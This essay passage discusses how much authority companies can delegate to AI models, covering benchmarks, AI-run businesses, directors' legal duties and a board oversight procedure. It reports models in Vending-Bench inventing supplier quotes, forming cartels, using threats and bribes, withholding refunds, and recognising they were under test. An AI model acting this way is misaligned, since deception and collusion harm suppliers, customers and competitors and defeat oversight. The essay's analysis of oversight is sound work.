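| Adviser | Proposes options and argues for them | Recommends buying the competitor |
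| Operator within limits | Makes recurring decisions under fixed rules | Sets spare-part prices within 5% of the list price |
| Chief executive | Proposes or makes major commitments | Buys the competitor |

At the first two tiers, people still make every decision. The tier depends on how much authority the company grants the model, not on how difficult its reasoning is. A model could control all of the pump maker's production using a simple sales forecast, or develop a new theory of the pump business with no authority at all. The essay predicts that companies will delegate first where they can measure performance best, which may not be where the reasoning is deepest.

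### When a model can move up a tier

According to the essay, four conditions determine how quickly companies will delegate. A company must be able to score decisions credibly and repeatedly, contain or reverse mistakes, state its goal in a way the model can't game, and hold somebody responsible. The table applies these conditions to three tasks.

| Condition | Trading shares | Pricing spare parts | Buying the competitor |
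|---|---|---|---|
| Results the firm can score | Within seconds or days | Within weeks | After years, and only once |
| Losses it can limit or undo | Yes, by capping positions | Yes, by capping price changes | Hardly |
| A goal that is hard to game | Mostly: profit for a given risk | Partly: high prices may drive customers away later | No: it depends on what the owners want |
| Someone who is accountable | The firm's managers | The head of sales | The board |

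People let trading programs make decisions because of their track records, which build up quickly. In the earlier example, it took about 190 decisions to tell a good record from chance. A trading program can make that many trades in a morning, but the pump maker, at three acquisitions a decade, would need more than 600 years to make that many acquisitions.

Skill alone doesn't make automated trading safe. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. American rules already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits, and chief executives had to certify those controls every year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, even though nobody had approved the individual trades.

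Strategy lacks the quick feedback and clear goal of trading, and competition may also push firms to delegate for different reasons. Trading firms could see quickly that programs were beating them, but the pump maker's rivals won't know for years whether a model makes better acquisitions than their managers do. Any pressure to delegate will therefore probably come from the model's speed and low cost.

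Spare-part pricing falls in between, and a company could reasonably delegate it if it limits both each decision and the decisions' combined effect. If the pump maker sells $40 million of spare parts a year at list price, a model that always charges 5% less could cost it $2 million while keeping every price within the limit for a single decision. The company could reduce that loss by pausing the model once average prices have fallen by, say, 2%.

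Before a board gives a model authority over major commitments, the essay recommends stress tests, clear liability rules, and a scorecard of the model's biases and appetite for risk. These would help, but in a stress test, as in other simulations, the designers decide in advance what can go wrong.

### What a badly stated goal can do

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, has shown what can happen when a model's only goal is money. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

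In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that the model also invented competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers and kept money it should have refunded to customers.

The worst conduct came in a second version of the test, the Arena, where several models run machines at the same location. Opus 5 at first refused to fix prices because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids it. But it later proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also used threats and bribes when GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't cooperate. Most cartels ended when Opus 5 undercut the others. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

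Rivals sometimes took advantage of Opus 5. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol once persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could email their "management" to report each other, but management always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

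The goal explains only part of this behaviour, because every model gets the same instructions and some behave much better than others. The table combines the solo results with what Andon Labs observed across its tests, mostly from its September report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance, solo test | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
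| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, formed cartels and refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

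GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, but it may simply be better at business, so its result doesn't show that lying is unprofitable. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5, but those balances come from the solo test, where there is nobody to collude with, so giving up cartels can't explain the difference. To find out how honesty affects earnings, researchers would have to run the same model with and without an instruction to obey the law and deceive nobody.

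TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents the July results as a warning to companies that plan to let AI handle pricing, purchasing or customer service. It also points out that a simulation can't prove a model would do the same in a live business. The models may also suspect that they are being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the paper that describes it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. A model may behave worse than it would in a real shop if it believes nobody is real, or better if it thinks someone is grading its ethics.

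The pump maker could create the same problem by judging a model on the wrong figure. Suppose a model runs its spare-parts business and the company judges it only on year-end cash. In early July, a customer who brings in $15,000 of profit a year asks for a $20,000 refund on faulty seals. Refusing saves the $20,000 but carries a 50% chance of losing the customer. By the end of December, the expected loss is 0.5 × $7,500 = $3,750, so the model appears to have gained $16,250. Over five years, the expected loss is 0.5 × $75,000 = $37,500, which leaves the company $17,500 worse off on average.

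A longer horizon would solve the refund problem but not the cartel problem. If fixing prices with the competitor would bring in $2 million and carried a 10% chance of a $10 million fine, the company would still gain $1 million on average. The company therefore has to forbid some actions outright, however profitable they would be, and check that the model doesn't take them.

### AI executives so far

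Most AI "chief executives" have had little authority. The Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft gave the title of rotating chief executive to a program called Tang Yu in 2022, and the spirits company Dictador gave a similar title to a robot called Mika the same year. Both served as decision-support tools while human executives made the major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

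Models have had more control over very small businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic reported that the model came close to succeeding but failed in curious ways.

In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced a bolder plan. It said it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, put an AI in charge and double the revenue within six months. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would only sign the acquisition documents, set up the bank accounts and file taxes, PYMNTS reported. Skyfall also promised to publish its failures. UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) called this the best part of the plan because AI companies rarely volunteer to be proved wrong.

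By November Skyfall had bought three businesses and put Steve, a network of AI agents, in charge of them. One business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, another's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business was too new to assess, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The first business met the revenue target, but it is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to Steve. Skyfall AI measured the growth over a quarter and said Steve had run the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall reported revenue, not profit, and a firm can raise revenue by spending more on advertising. Nobody ran a similar business without Steve for comparison. The second business's result may be better than it looks, since Skyfall says revenue there had been falling for five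 years and has now stabilised.

Steve also has less authority than the July plan suggested. A human owner sets the direction and makes the most important decisions. Before Steve takes any action, software checks it against a set of rules to determine whether Steve can act alone, must notify the owner when it acts, must ask for approval first, or may not act. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones. In the essay's terms, Steve is closer to an operator within limits, though Skyfall calls it the world's first AI chief executive.

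This arrangement is sensible. The owner sets some of the rules, and the system learns others over time. Steve can also change its own code and instructions, as it did after two of its agents kept passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. Skyfall says such changes have to stay within the owner's limits, but an owner should still check whether a learned rule can ever allow something the original rules would have stopped.

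A test with real money in late 2026 went worse. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742.

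GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. A model that did nothing would have beaten it. The result is weak evidence of whether the businesses could have succeeded, because 77 hours is very short and many human founders would also have lost money by then. But it is another example of how much rankings depend on the measure. Judging managers by profit over a few days rewards them for not trying, just as judging them by their bank balance at the end of the year rewards them for refusing refunds.

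All of these businesses were much smaller than the pump maker, and none of the models had to keep skilled employees from leaving after a merger. Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, accepts that the company's technology can't replace the human relationships in a business, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*.

### What the law expects of directors

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The state's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, so neither a program nor another company can serve as one. The board can delegate a great deal of work, but the company's business remains under the board's direction. If the pump maker merged with its competitor, its board would normally have to approve the merger agreement itself.

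Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to people and their competence, so it is uncertain whether it would also protect a director who relied directly on a model. A director would probably be safer relying on a finance chief who had used the model, checked its output and could answer questions about it.

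How the board reaches its decision matters too. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a meeting of about two hours, relying mainly on a 20-minute presentation. A board that bought a competitor because a model gave the deal an 85% chance, without asking what the figure was based on, would be taking a similar risk.

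Directors face less financial risk than this case suggests. Since 1986 Delaware has let companies adopt a charter provision that spares directors from paying shareholders damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director of a company to be a natural person, whereas Delaware requires all directors to be. The Act also requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They can take advice from a model, but they must decide for themselves whether to follow it. They can also delegate, but they must keep supervising. An English court made this clear when it disqualified several former managers of Barings Bank from serving as company directors because they had failed to supervise a trader whose hidden losses destroyed the bank in 1995.

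The European Union's AI Act is more specific about oversight. For systems it classes as high-risk, the people in charge should understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to override or stop it. The list of high-risk uses includes decisions about dismissing employees but not corporate strategy. A model that advised the pump maker to buy a competitor with a factory in Germany would probably fall outside these rules, while one that chose which of the factory's workers to dismiss could fall within them.

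### An oversight procedure for one acquisition

The pump maker's board could use a model as an adviser on the $100 million purchase and let it do some of the preparatory work on its own. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, and the figures are only examples.

The board first writes a one-page brief. The executive who proposed the deal shouldn't write it alone, because the wording could favour the purchase. The brief states what the owners want, the largest loss the firm can survive (here $60 million) and the options, which include building a factory and doing nothing. The model then lists what the brief leaves out, and the board decides whether to revise the brief.

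Next, the board sets the model's permissions, using the same four levels as Skyfall.

| Level | What the model may do |
|---|---|
| Act alone | Read company files, collect public information, make forecasts |
| Act and notify | Ask staff for missing data, buy market reports for up to $2,000 each and $20,000 in total |
| Ask first | Contact the competitor's customers or suppliers, share company figures with bankers |
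| Never | Discuss prices with the competitor, make an offer, change its own permissions |

The ban on discussing prices matters because the two firms remain competitors until the deal closes. A helpful model that compared price lists with the other firm could cause an antitrust violation that no one intended.

After reading the due diligence file, each director privately writes down a choice and the estimated chance that the purchase will succeed. The company logs the model's recommendation at the same time, before either side has seen the other's answer, so neither can influence the other.

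Some events automatically pause the process and send the matter to a named director:

- The model's recommendation changes when someone rewords the brief or reverses the order of the options.
- The model's estimate of the chance of success differs from the directors' median by more than 20 percentage points.
- The model finds signs of fraud or a large hidden debt.
- The model tries to do something outside its permissions.
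- The seller raises the price above the board's ceiling.

The process stays paused until that director responds. In Vending-Bench, the models could carry on after an empty reply from management, which made reporting a problem almost pointless.

Suppose the model puts the chance of success at 75% and the directors' median is 50%, which triggers a pause. As in the first example, the competitor will be worth $180 million if the purchase succeeds and $50 million if it doesn't. With a chance of success *p*, its average value in millions of dollars is

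180*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 130*p*

The competitor is worth $147.5 million on average by the model's estimate and $115 million by the directors' estimate. Building a factory would gain $10 million on average, so buying the competitor is better only at prices below $137.5 million by the model's estimate, or below $105 million by the directors'. Both estimates support buying at $100 million, but they would lead to very different bids if the seller asked for more.

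The named director asks each side what information it has that the other lacks. Two directors have heard that the competitor's chief engineer plans to leave and take a team. The board confirms this and gives the model the information, and the model lowers its estimate to 60%. The average value is now $128 million, so the purchase is a better choice than the factory at any price below $118 million.

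But the board can't bid that much. If the company paid $118 million and the purchase failed, it would lose $68 million, more than the $60 million it can survive. The loss limit in the brief therefore caps the bid at $110 million, and the model has no authority to change that limit.

Any single director can pause the purchase, because a pause usually does little harm, but only the full board can commit the money. If the board goes against the model's recommendation, it records why. "The chief engineer is leaving" is a reason someone can check later. "The deal doesn't feel right" may also be worth recording, so the company can learn how often such feelings prove right.

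The log should contain the model version, the documents and instructions it received, all its answers, including unused ones, the directors' private estimates, and every pause and override. It should also contain forecasts that can be checked soon, such as how many of the competitor's engineers will still be there after six months.

These forecasts let the company score its overrides without waiting years for the final result. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that at least 90% of the engineers stay, and a director lowers this to 40%. If fewer stay, the model's squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 and the director's is 0.4² = 0.16, so the override improved the forecast. One case proves little, but a hundred would show the company whether its directors improve on the model, and on which subjects.

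The procedure takes several weeks of work, which is reasonable for a decision that commits $100 million but far too much for setting the price of a seal.

### Is a human signature worth having?

A person who approves a model's decisions may stop paying attention. A manager who spends one minute on each of 240 price changes a day needs four hours to approve them. If nearly all of the changes are fine, the manager will probably start approving them without checking, and the company will have hardly any oversight even though a person signed off on every decision.

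A company can measure how often a manager catches bad decisions before approving them. Airports test the people who watch baggage scanners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays. The pump maker could likewise add 20 deliberately bad price changes to the manager's queue, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. If the manager catches only four, the approval step provides little protection.

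Careful human review can also lower accuracy when the model is better at the task. In the earlier example, the model picked the better of two acquisitions 65% of the time, but managers who consulted it got 60% right. If the better acquisition is worth $20 million more, giving the managers the final say costs 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million per decision on average. The true cost could be lower, or even negative, if the managers have information about the targets that isn't available to the model.

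The usual reply is that a human decision-maker serves purposes besides accuracy. Sam Altman expects an AI to run OpenAI better than he does one day, but he has also said that people "don't really want an AI CEO". His reason, quoted by Novak, is that they want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and whom to hold accountable for bad ones. The point doesn't depend on who makes it, though Altman has an obvious interest in keeping his job. A person who can lose a job or a reputation has a reason to take care before approving a decision. Lenders and employees can question that person, and a court can order an explanation.

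Novak replies that executives like Sam Altman rarely face consequences anyway, and doubts that Altman will be held accountable for OpenAI's agents hacking several companies. Delaware's protection for careless directors gives this criticism some support. But if human accountability is already weak, letting a model decide with nobody answering for the decision would weaken it further.

The opposite failure is to hold someone responsible for a mistake they had no real power to prevent. If a bad price gets through, the company can blame the manager with 240 approvals a day, although the fault lies with whoever designed the job. Accountability gives people a reason to take care only if they have the time, information and authority to do so.

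The person who answers for a decision doesn't always have to approve it. For spare-part prices, the pump maker could drop individual approvals and make the head of sales responsible for the limits, the monitoring and the choice of model, much as the chief executives of American brokers answer for their firms' trading controls. If reviewing 5,000 price changes a year made each one $100 worse on average, dropping the reviews would save $500,000 a year.

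The directors should decide on the acquisition themselves, even if their involvement makes the decision somewhat less accurate. They are legally responsible for it, they know what the owners want, and they will have to defend the purchase to lenders and staff for years. On a $100 million purchase, a board might reasonably accept losing $1 million on average to keep the decision with the directors. If models become much better than directors at judging acquisitions, that loss will grow, and boards will have a stronger reason to let the model choose among the targets while still deciding for themselves whether to buy at all.
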